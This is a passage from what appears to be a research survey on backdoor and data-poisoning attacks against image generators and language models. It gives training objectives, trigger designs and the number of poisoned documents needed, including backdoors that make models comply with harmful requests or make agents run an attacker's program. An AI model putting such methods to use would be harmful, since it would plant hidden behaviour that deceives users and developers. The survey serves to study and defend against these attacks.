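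The attack did not change the part of StyleGAN that draws pictures. That part could already draw a stop sign, much as the untampered GANs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments could produce pictures from outside their training data. The attack only created a latent vector that leads to the stop sign. The example shows that an attacker can alter a large, commercial-quality generator with little effort, but the shortcut depends on StyleGAN's 18 separate inputs, and a large generator without them might take more work.

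### Marked noise in diffusion models

Diffusion models build an image over many steps, so an attacker has to teach the model a whole path from a marked starting point to the target. Two groups published ways to do this in 2023.

Chou, Chen and Ho, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion. Ordinary training mixes a real image with increasing amounts of noise. For poisoned examples, BadDiffusion changes the mixture to

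x′_t = √ᾱ_t · x′₀ + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x′₀ is the target and r is a training image with the trigger pattern stamped on it. As t grows, the target fades out and r fades in. At the last step, what remains is noise centred on r, whereas ordinary training ends with noise centred on zero.

The loss for poisoned examples is

‖ε + κ_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate and κ_t is a number that depends on the step. For clean examples, the loss is the ordinary one. The network thus learns to estimate plain noise from an ordinary starting point, but noise plus a share of r from a marked one. When the sampler subtracts this estimate again and again, it removes r along with the noise and uncovers the target. In one demonstration, a generator of faces produced a fixed picture of a cat whenever a pattern of eyeglasses was present in the starting noise.

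The attacker needs to change the training data and the loss, but can start from a model that someone else has trained. The user can run the standard sampler. Diffusion models also repair damaged images that the user supplies, which may make a trigger easier to deliver than in random noise. Chou and colleagues count a trigger in such an image as a way to activate the backdoor.

TrojDiff, by Chen, Song and Li (2023), also shifts the noise towards a trigger. Its mixture for poisoned examples is

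x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γε + μ)

Here μ is a scaled version of the trigger image, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much random noise remains. The trigger can be an image blended into all of the noise or a patch in one part of it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of target: a class the model normally produces, such as a particular type of object; a class it was never meant to produce; and a single picture, such as one of Mickey Mouse.

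BadDiffusion trains the network to include the trigger image in its estimate, so the ordinary sampler removes it. In TrojDiff, the network estimates only ε, and a special sampler subtracts the shift, μ, at each step. Chen and colleagues assume that the user runs the ordinary sampler on ordinary noise, and that the attacker has a separate sampling procedure for triggered noise. As designed, TrojDiff therefore requires control of the training run and some control over how the finished model generates images. This is considerably more access than an attacker needs to manipulate training data, the subject of the paper's opening question.

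Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, then generalised BadDiffusion. They write the objective as

minimise −(η_c · log p_θ(x₀) + η_p · log p_θ(x′₀))

where p_θ(x₀) is the probability that the model gives to ordinary images and p_θ(x′₀) the probability that it gives to the target. The weights η_c and η_p play the role of λ. Since neither probability can be computed directly, training uses a weighted sum of two noise-estimation losses instead.

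*VillanDiffusion* generalises BadDiffusion to models that mix image and noise according to other schedules, and to more samplers. Some samplers add fresh random noise at each step, while others, including many of the fast ones, are deterministic. BadDiffusion works poorly with deterministic samplers because it always trains the network for the random case. *VillanDiffusion* shows that the amount of r the network must include in its estimate is proportional to 2/(1 + ζ), where ζ is 1 for a random sampler and 0 for a deterministic one, so a deterministic sampler needs twice the correction.

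This dependence on ζ also limits the attacker, who must train the backdoor for one type of sampler while the user may choose another. Reports that a diffusion backdoor works, or that a defence stops it, should therefore name the sampler.

Chou and colleagues also extended the method to triggers in captions. These need no correction for r, because the starting noise is ordinary and only the text changes. If c is the encoded clean caption, c′ the encoded caption with the trigger, x a clean image and y the target, the loss is

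η_c · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + η_p · ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

where x_t and y_t are noisy versions of the two images. They trained this version on Stable Diffusion as a LoRA add-on and left the text encoder unchanged. The unchanged encoder imposed a limit. For some triggers, it produced almost the same vectors with and without the trigger, so the denoiser could not tell the captions apart. The target then appeared about equally often for both, and the backdoor was no longer hidden.

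### Text-to-image models, component by component

Lin and colleagues write generation as w = M(y, ε), where y is the prompt and ε is the noise. BadDiffusion and TrojDiff put the trigger in the noise, while most attacks on text-to-image models put it in the prompt. Lin and colleagues also sort attacks by target into five types: the triggered model may produce one fixed image, add a patch to an otherwise normal image, replace one object with another, add an object, or add a style. Backdoors in classifiers have only one type of target, a wrong label.

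The oldest of these attacks changes only the text encoder. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, start with two copies of a clean encoder. They keep one copy, E, fixed as the teacher and train the other, Ẽ, with

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

The utility term measures how far Ẽ's vectors for ordinary prompts are from E's, and the backdoor term measures how far Ẽ's vectors for triggered prompts are from E's vectors for a text the attacker chose. After training, Ẽ gives a triggered prompt about a boat on a lake nearly the same vectors as a description of the singer Rick Astley, so the unmodified denoiser generates an image of Astley.

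The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and some ordinary English text, but no images, no original training data and no knowledge of the victim's other software. Several image generators have used encoders from the CLIP family, so one altered encoder could affect more than one of them. The trigger can be a word, an emoji or a character that resembles an ordinary letter. Struppek and colleagues point out that a malicious tool for improving prompts could insert the trigger into someone else's prompt.

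One version of the attack replaces the meaning of the whole prompt with that of a fixed text, and the other changes a single attribute and keeps the rest. The first version probably explains why RickRolling preserved so few unrelated prompt details in Lin and colleagues' comparison, since the denoiser never receives those details if every triggered prompt produces the same vectors. Attacks on the encoder can also produce only what a text can describe and the clean denoiser can already generate.

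BadT2I changes the denoiser instead. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, trained it to add a patch, replace an object or add a style. For the patch, the loss is

λ · E[‖ε_θ(z_p,t, t, c_tr) − ε‖²] + (1 − λ) · E[‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²]

The first term is the ordinary diffusion training loss on patched images with triggered captions. Here z_p,t is a noisy patched image in compressed form, and c_tr is the encoded caption. The second term keeps the model close to ε̂, a frozen copy of the clean denoiser, on ordinary captions.

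To replace dogs with cats, Zhai and colleagues take pictures of cats and change their captions to mention dogs and include the trigger. The altered model receives the false caption and the frozen copy receives the true one, while the loss penalises any difference between their noise estimates. The altered model thus learns to treat "dog" with the trigger as the frozen copy treats "cat". This needs at most 500 pictures of the two kinds of object, because the frozen copy can already generate cats.

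The term "data poisoning" in the paper's title could mislead, because Zhai and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training process. The second term of the loss requires a clean model running alongside the altered one, and someone who could only place captioned pictures on the web could not add that term.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor through personalisation methods such as DreamBooth, which teach an image generator a new subject from a handful of photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker pairs the photographs with words that do not match them. The trigger can be a new word or one that the model already knows, and Huang and colleagues found new words markedly more effective. According to the 2023 version of the paper, both variants train only one module of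 the model.

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues' attack is ordinary personalisation with mismatched words and pictures. For example, an add-on that teaches a model a new word for a cat becomes an attack if the supplier says the word means "dog".

Direct editing requires no training at all. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, change matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Let W be an original matrix, W′ the edited one, c_trigger the vector for the trigger text and c_target the vector for the attacker's text. The objective, as *REDEditing* (2025) prints it apart from the choice of letters, is to minimise

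‖W′ · c_trigger − W · c_target‖² + ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes the edited layer respond to the trigger as the original layer responds to the target. The second term penalizes any other change. The expression is quadratic in W′, so a formula gives the best W′ directly, as in linear regression. The attacker needs the weights but no images or captions, and the edit changes 2.2% of the model's parameters.

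The second term serves the same purpose as a stealth term but uses no ordinary prompts. EvilEdit relies instead on the assumption that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the outputs. Outputs may still change for prompts whose vectors resemble the trigger's, which a loss computed on ordinary prompts could detect.

The table arranges these attacks by the component they change and by Lin and colleagues' five target types.

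| Attack | Component changed | What the attacker needs | Target types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | The encoder and ordinary text | Replaced object, added object, added style |
| VillanDiffusion, caption version | Denoiser, through a LoRA add-on | The model, captioned images and a target image | Fixed image |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | The model, captioned images and control of the loss | Patch, replaced object, added style |
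| Personalisation | One module, which depends on the method | The model and a few mismatched pictures | Replaced object |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices in the denoiser | The model's weights | Replaced object |

An attacker with access to one component can often carry out the attack without access to the others. If a user assembles an image generator from downloaded parts, a clean denoiser therefore does not protect against a compromised text encoder, nor does a clean text encoder protect against a compromised denoiser.

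These attacks date from 2022 to 2024 and were tested mainly on Stable Diffusion. Model editing has remained an influential approach. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also treats inserting a backdoor as a light edit to cross-attention, but it makes the edit by distillation and ties the trigger to the meaning of a prompt.

### Several backdoors in one model

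Most of this research assumes one attacker and one release. Popular models, however, pass through many hands, and several people could add backdoors to the same model without knowing about each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, study this situation. Their backdoors have the form

(c_s, t) → c_t

where c_s is a concept in the prompt, t is a trigger word and c_t is the concept that replaces c_s. A prompt for a stop sign might produce a speed-limit sign when it contains the trigger. The same trigger should have no effect in a prompt about a cat. This adds a third aim to fidelity and stealth, because the trigger has to do nothing when it appears with the wrong concept.

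Backdoors of this kind tend to damage each other as they accumulate. Suppose one attacker turns dogs into cats and another turns dogs into horses, each with a different trigger. The two backdoors are logically compatible, but both change how the model represents "dog", so training for one can undo training for the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also describe interference within the image. Cross-attention links words to regions of an image, and when the links for several altered concepts overlap, objects lose their shape and position. In the worst case, image quality collapses for ordinary prompts too. Earlier researchers called this "implosion" and studied it as a separate attack.

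The Hydra method is meant to prevent the collapse. It selects triggers that suit their targets and disturb other concepts as little as possible, then trains on several objectives at once. Its loss is a weighted sum, L = Σ λ_k · L_k, which extends the two-term loss to many tasks. The attacker needs the model's weights and a set of poisoned text–image pairs, but does not change the model's architecture. With eight simulated attackers and 500 pairs of concepts, about 95% of triggered prompts produced the target.

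The result is evidence that a single model can hold hundreds of separate backdoors, but it is less convincing as evidence that independent attackers could add them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume that contributors do not coordinate their triggers or concepts, but Hydra chooses triggers partly by how little they interfere with the other concepts being added. An attacker who does not know what later contributors will add cannot account for those concepts when choosing a trigger. If later contributors use ordinary methods, the interference that Hydra was designed to avoid could return and weaken the earlier backdoors without anyone trying to remove them.

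## Attacks by someone who controls only part of the training data

Few people can change a developer's loss function, but anyone can put a document or a captioned picture on the web. Image generators learn from 500 million to 5 billion scraped pictures, and Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) note in *Nightshade* that the collectors of these datasets typically remove only pictures whose captions are missing or do not fit. Developers also get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, who could include an attacker. In either case, the developer trains with the ordinary loss, which has no fidelity or stealth term.

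The danger from this attacker depends on how much of the training data the attack must poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical dataset for training language models. An outsider has little chance of carrying out an attack that needs 10% of the data, but many people could carry out one that needs a few hundred documents.

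### The 10% result for GANs

The 10% figure comes from the GANs that Rawat and colleagues poisoned through the training set alone. Suppose the developer has 60,000 clean images, the size of one of their datasets. The attacker then needs

p / (p + 60,000) ≥ 0.1, so p ≥ 60,000 / 9 ≈ 6,667

A GAN that learned this mixture perfectly would produce a target for one ordinary latent vector in ten, and someone who generated 20 pictures would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one. With only 250 target images, about one output in 241 would be a target. The attack would be much less conspicuous, but the share of target images would be far below the level at which the GANs reproduced the target well. Because the attack has no trigger, the share of target images in the training data determines both how well the model learns the target and how often users see it.

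For a dataset of 600 million pictures, the same calculation gives 67 million target images, and numbers like this made poisoning a large model look impractical. The calculation uses the whole dataset because a GAN's training images come with no captions or other inputs that could set the poisoned ones apart. A text-to-image model, however, learns what to draw for each prompt, so the number of poisoned pictures needed depends mainly on how many clean pictures have similar captions.

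### Poisoned pictures with captions

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) adapted BadNets, a classic attack on image classifiers, to diffusion models. They stamped a small pattern on pictures of various objects and captioned them all as one target class, such as garbage trucks. They did not change the loss or the sampler. They tested the attack on a small diffusion model and Stable Diffusion, poisoning 1% to 20% of the training set.

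At a 10% poisoning rate, 54% of 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the garbage-truck prompt contained the pattern and showed something other than a garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26.1% were normal. The damage was confined to this class, since the FID for the other prompts was 22.88, compared with 22.91 for a clean model.

The dataset has ten classes. If they are about equal in size, poisoning 10% of the dataset produced about as many poisoned pictures as there were clean pictures of garbage trucks, so about half of the pictures with the garbage truck caption carried the pattern. The trained model put the pattern on 73.4% of its outputs for that prompt, an increase that Pan and colleagues call "trigger amplification". When they poisoned less than 5% of the dataset, the pattern appeared mostly on pictures that matched the prompt, but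 from 5% upwards it appeared mostly on pictures of the wrong thing.

This attack does not meet Rawat and colleagues' stealth aim, since an ordinary prompt triggers it. Lin and colleagues, who call the attack BiBadDiff, tested it independently with longer and more varied prompts than Pan and colleagues' fixed template. It achieved an ASR of only 34.1% with 850 poisoned examples, while BadT2I, whose attacker controls the loss, achieved 99.6% with 500. Lin and colleagues suggest that poisoning a small part of a dataset works less well under practical conditions.

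The low ASR may instead reflect damage to the whole model from training on a small set of pictures with near-identical captions. In their other measurements, the BiBadDiff model had an FID of 105.20 on ordinary prompts, compared with 21.34 for BadT2I, and it got only 19.5% of the details in those prompts right. If that damage explains the low ASR, the result is weak evidence about poisoning itself, although an attack that works only on a model this badly damaged would not be much of a threat.

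Jang and colleagues ran their logo attack both with and without a condition, which allows a cleaner comparison. They blended logos into pictures in datasets that people download to fine-tune image generators, and left the captions unchanged. In the conditional version, they tied the logo to a stock phrase in the captions or to pictures of one everyday object. The table gives the share of generated pictures that contained the logo.

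| Share of dataset poisoned | No condition | Stock phrase | Everyday object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

A conditional attack that poisoned 5% of the data had about the same effect as an unconditional attack that poisoned all of it. The unconditional attack resembles the GAN case, since every clean picture weakens it. It still barely reduced measured quality, with the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, falling from 0.314 to 0.313. Human reviewers rejected few of the poisoned pictures. GPT-4o did little better with single pictures, but detected the repeated logo when Jang and colleagues showed it several pictures together and asked about the set.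 A developer who screens pictures one at a time could therefore miss an attack that comparing them would reveal.

Nightshade corrupts a single concept in a general-purpose model and needs no secret trigger. Shan and colleagues intend it partly for artists to use against companies that scrape their work without permission. They attribute its success to "concept sparsity", meaning that each concept appears in only a small share of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, and even "dog" appears in only about 0.1%.

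Corrupting a concept took 500 to 1,000 poisoned examples when the pictures were simply mislabelled. Shan and colleagues optimised the pictures to reinforce one another's effects on training, and 50 were then usually enough to make Stable Diffusion XL draw cows when prompted for cars. The effect spread to related concepts, and about 250 separate attacks on one model left it unable to generate meaningful images.

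Concept sparsity probably explains only part of this. One-tenth of a per cent of 600 million pictures is still 600,000 pictures of dogs, so 1,000 poisoned ones would make up less than 0.2% of the pictures for that concept. It may also matter that companies often update a finished model on new pictures instead of training from scratch, because during an update the poison competes directly only with the new pictures. The results show that a percentage of the whole dataset is a poor measure of how much poison an attacker needs.

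### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier research on language models also measured poison as a percentage of the training text, typically 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning a fixed percentage takes more documents, and the attack should become less practical as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the study that recommended it for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and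 repeated the training with three random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it at any point during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

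The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor about equally well. Models of different sizes also learned it at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

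Because model size and dataset size increased together, more clean text might have weakened the poison while larger models learned more from each example, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text help to separate these effects. At a fixed model size, a fourfold increase in clean text changed the attack little, so dilution alone seems to have little effect, at least over that range.

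Souly and colleagues then tried two other behaviours. In the first, the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through training, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

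The second behaviour was complying with harmful requests, which Souly and colleagues added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through fine-tuning data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, that model reached an ASR above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Based on fitted curves, the required number appears to grow roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset. As n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, so the curve is unreliable far outside that range.

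Continued training on clean text weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with a German backdoor and an ASR near 100%, and trained them for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The ASR fell slowly, and in one experiment the decline was roughly logarithmic. Models that had received the poison in different mixtures lost the backdoor at different speeds, despite similar starting ASRs. In Llama, the ASR fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues did not run these tests on the gibberish backdoor, which gave their strongest result on planting a backdoor, so they do not show how long it lasts.

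### Other behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to plant documents while the number an attacker needs stays nearly constant. Applying this to a large commercial model requires assuming that much more clean data still wouldn't weaken the attack, that larger models need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones, that the attacker's chosen behaviour is about as easy to learn as gibberish, and that the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a product.

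The evidence on dilution covers only models of up to 13 billion weights and datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which the doubled datasets barely test. Dilution could plausibly stay weak, however, because if a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, every document that contains it is poisoned, however large the dataset. The poison then makes up 100% of the relevant examples, compared with about half in Pan and colleagues' experiment and 10% in the GANs.

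More recent fine-tuning experiments complicate the rule that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, because the size of the dataset mattered as well as the number of poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models to answer one named user in German. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, learned this from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. It also failed to learn it from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, when the attack succeeded at most 4% of the time. Clean data therefore strengthened the attack over a wide range. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the attack once a typical training step contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the attack still worked alongside 400,000 clean examples.

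The assumption about model size is the best supported, although only for small models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents, when triggered, issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The larger models were clearly more vulnerable to the same poison. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, 13.1% of triggered prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the comparison provides no evidence about dilution.

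The same experiment suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At Hu and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.0005%, the poison came to 500,000 tokens, close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000. The attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time at that rate, but far less reliably than the gibberish attack. The kind of trigger also mattered. The 92.7% figure is for a trigger that can appear in a user's own requests, while a rare string hidden in other text the agent reads reached only 10.5%, so choosing a trigger that is absent from clean text does not guarantee a strong backdoor.

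Some changes in behaviour have no threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make models prefer one of two named entities. Without poison, a model with 65 million weights preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Ordinary text presumably also discusses both entities, so the poison has to outweigh it, as in Nightshade. A rule derived from rare triggers may not hold for this kind of propaganda.

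*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses similar poison (gibberish and switches to French) but derives its scaling laws from performance on clean text. Its exponents, which differ between regimes, describe how poison degrades ordinary output, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned samples.

As for surviving the training that follows, Souly and colleagues' German backdoors mostly did not, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor did.

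### Poison passed on through synthetic images

Developers who have too few real pictures often add generated ones to their training data. A tampered generator could then poison their model even if they have never handled a suspicious file from the web. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this route from diffusion models to image classifiers in *Data-Chain Backdoor*.

In one attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to the pictures of one class and keeps the correct labels. A diffusion model trained on these pictures learns the pattern as part of what the class looks like and reproduces it in new pictures. The victim generates pictures of every class in the normal way, mixes them with an equal number of real ones and trains a classifier, which learns to associate the pattern with the class. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will tend to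 assign it to that class.

Lu and colleagues compared this with putting the pattern directly into the classifier's training data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for four existing types of pattern on small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Pattern | Directly poisoned | Through the generator, all pictures of the class marked | Through the generator, half marked |
|---|---|---|---|
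| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |

The generator reproduced simple patterns almost intact, while finely detailed ones lost some of their strength. The generator's FID was between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 without poison, and the classifiers were slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained only on clean real data. The usual quality checks would therefore not have revealed a problem at either stage.

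The attacks used a lot of poisoned data. Marking every picture in one of ten classes poisons about 10% of the generator's training set, and marking only half of them weakened the attack considerably. An outsider posting pictures on the web could hardly poison that much of a large generator's training set, so the likelier attacker is the supplier of the generator or of a small specialised dataset. Poisoned data alone also had little effect on an existing large model. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on marked pictures in the ordinary way, the resulting classifier had an ASR of only 2.5%. They raised this to 46.5% by changing the pattern and the loss function, which requires control of the training.

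Pan and colleagues had found that a poisoned generator can have the opposite effect. They trained one classifier on a dataset in which 1% of the images carried a pattern and a false label, and another on images from a diffusion model trained on that dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) was 87.1% for the first classifier and 0.65% for the second. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the generator mostly drew the right object for each label, with or without the pattern, and so corrected the false labels that the attack depended on. This protection was unreliable. When 5% of the images were poisoned, the second classifier's ASR was 55.6%, and with another dataset and pattern it was 47.7% even at 1%. Lu and colleagues' attack uses correct labels, so the generator has no false labels to correct.

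Poison can also pass from one generator to another without anyone deliberately poisoning the second. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on pictures from a model that had learned to add a logo. In four trials, the share of pictures with the logo fell from 51% in the first model to 43% in the second, from 48% to 41%, from 43% to 35%, and from 18% to 7%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from diffusion models. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, points out that poison may spread differently through flow-based generators, which learn a continuous path from noise to image instead of a series of denoising steps. Jang and colleagues poisoned one such generator, FLUX, directly. When all the training pictures contained the logo, 23.9% of the pictures FLUX generated did too. It is still unknown whether a second model would pick up the logo from those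 generated pictures.

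## Concealment, output quality and attack success

Papers on backdoors use the word "stealth" for different properties. Rawat and colleagues use "attack stealth" to mean the quality of a model's output on ordinary inputs, which most other researchers call utility. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, use the word mainly for triggers that a person cannot see in an input. *TooBad* (2026), which presents another attack on diffusion models, reports under "stealthiness" how detection tools perform against that attack. Fidelity, the accuracy of the triggered output, is a different property.

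A model can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The computation bypass, for instance, has perfect utility and fidelity but is obvious to anyone who inspects the file. Detection also depends on where inspectors look, because an attack can look stealthy by one measure and leave conspicuous traces elsewhere. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures the traces that attacks on image classifiers leave in the inputs, in the network's internal features and in its weights.

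### Why quality might fall

*TooBad* calls the trade-off between utility and attack performance "inherent". The usual reasoning is that a network has a limited number of weights, so a hidden behaviour takes up capacity that ordinary outputs would otherwise use. The quality of ordinary outputs should then fall, and fall further as the attacker requires the model to reproduce the target more accurately.

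A weak version of this follows from the attacker's loss, L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity. Let θ₀ be the weights with the lowest possible stealth loss. Whatever weights θ* the attacker ends up with,

L_stealth(θ*) ≥ L_stealth(θ₀)

because θ₀ is the minimum by definition. If training always found the exact minimum of the combined loss, a larger λ could never raise the fidelity loss or lower the stealth loss. But the inequality gives no size for the cost, which could be too small to notice. Real training also stops short of the minimum, and testers usually measure FID rather than the loss itself, so a backdoored model can even score better than a clean one.

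### GANs and autoencoders

Rawat and colleagues attacked three small generators: a GAN and a VAE for handwritten digits, and a GAN for small colour photographs. They chose a cartoon devil's face as the target because it looks nothing like the training images. They averaged their results over five random triggers. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Attack | Digit GAN: FID | Target distortion | Digit VAE: FID | Target distortion | Photo GAN: FID | Target distortion |
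|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.676 | – | 35.773 | – | 51.425 | – |
| BAAAN | 9.712 | 0.143 | – | – | 54.311 | 1.023 |
| TrAIL | 7.878 | 0.156 | 36.377 | 1.996 | 53.561 | 2.261 |
| ReD | 7.040 | 0.008 | 36.466 | 0.042 | 51.524 | 0.003 |
| ReX | 6.984 | 0.407 | 35.776 | 0.509 | 51.625 | 0.003 |

The triggered GANs all produced a close likeness of the devil's face. The ReX results also indicate roughly how much FID varies for reasons unrelated to visible quality. On digits, ReX changed ordinary images by a total squared difference of less than 0.1 over 784 pixels, a change nobody could see, yet its FID is 0.69 lower than the clean generator's. On photographs, ReX has a slightly worse FID than ReD, although its ordinary outputs are about 470 times closer to the originals in squared difference.

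On digits, only BAAAN clearly reduced output quality, with an FID 27% above the clean generator's. On photographs, BAAAN and TrAIL raised FID by 5.6% and 4.2%, respectively. Both attacks train a generator from scratch, and FID can vary between training runs even without a backdoor, so some of the increase may be unrelated to the attack. Comparing the results with several clean training runs would help show how much.

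Salem and colleagues, who developed BAAAN, found less damage in their own tests. Their backdoored GANs for digits, photographs and faces had FIDs of 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5. The digit GAN's score was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, and the other two were 1% to 2% better. The targets in these tests were subsets of the ordinary outputs, which are presumably easier to add than a devil's face. They also made a photograph generator that drew digits when triggered. Its FID on ordinary inputs was again 8.7, which they describe as 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. The clean GANs in the two photograph comparisons must therefore have scored about 8.8 and 8.6, a larger difference than the effects being measured.

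For autoencoders, Salem and colleagues report that the average squared error in reconstructing ordinary images rose by 0.0004 to 0.0009. The original errors were also small. For example, when the target was a photographic negative, the error on faces rose from roughly 0.0027 to 0.0031, an increase of about 16%.

Rawat and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and every value from 1 to 100 gave an effective attack. They attribute this to the spare capacity of their GANs. The VAE has only 195,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the GANs, but its FID still rose by no more than 2%, so it apparently also had enough spare capacity for one extra image. ReX largely avoids the capacity problem because it adds new weights.

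ReD changed the generator's normal output more when the hidden behaviour was more complicated. Its expected distortion was 0.11 when the hidden output was a single picture, but 17.3 when a digit generator had to draw clothing for infinitely many triggers. On the clothing task, ReX changed the digits much less, with an expected distortion of 0.855, but drew worse clothing. Its clothing had an FID of 3.665, compared with 0.974 for ReD and 0.412 for the separate clothing generator that both were imitating. There seems to be a trade-off between preserving the digits and drawing good clothing, although Rawat and colleagues still rate the stealth of both attacks as high.

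The choice of trigger also matters. Rawat and colleagues compared randomly drawn triggers with a vector of all zeros and a vector of extreme values that ordinary draws would almost never produce. The table gives the FID on ordinary inputs.

| Attack | Digits: random | Digits: zeros | Digits: extreme | Photos: random | Photos: zeros | Photos: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 7.9 | 277.5 | 7.0 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 51.8 |
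| ReD | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 52.8 |
| ReX | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 52.7 |

With the zero vector as trigger, TrAIL ruined the digit generator's ordinary output. On photographs it failed both to preserve ordinary output and to reproduce the target, with target distortion rising from 2.3 to 257. Rawat and colleagues could not find a value of λ that balanced the two aims reasonably. They say ReD's FID did not get worse, but on photographs it was about 4.5 points higher with the zero vector than with random triggers.

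The geometry of the latent space may explain part of this. With 100 normally distributed coordinates, two random draws usually lie about √200 ≈ 14 apart, while the zero vector lies about √100 = 10 from nearly every draw. The generator therefore has less distance in which to change from the target back to ordinary pictures. This would not explain why TrAIL's FID reached 277.5 on digits but only 62.2 on photographs. There is only one zero vector to test, so the 277.5 could reflect a single failed training run.

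### Diffusion models

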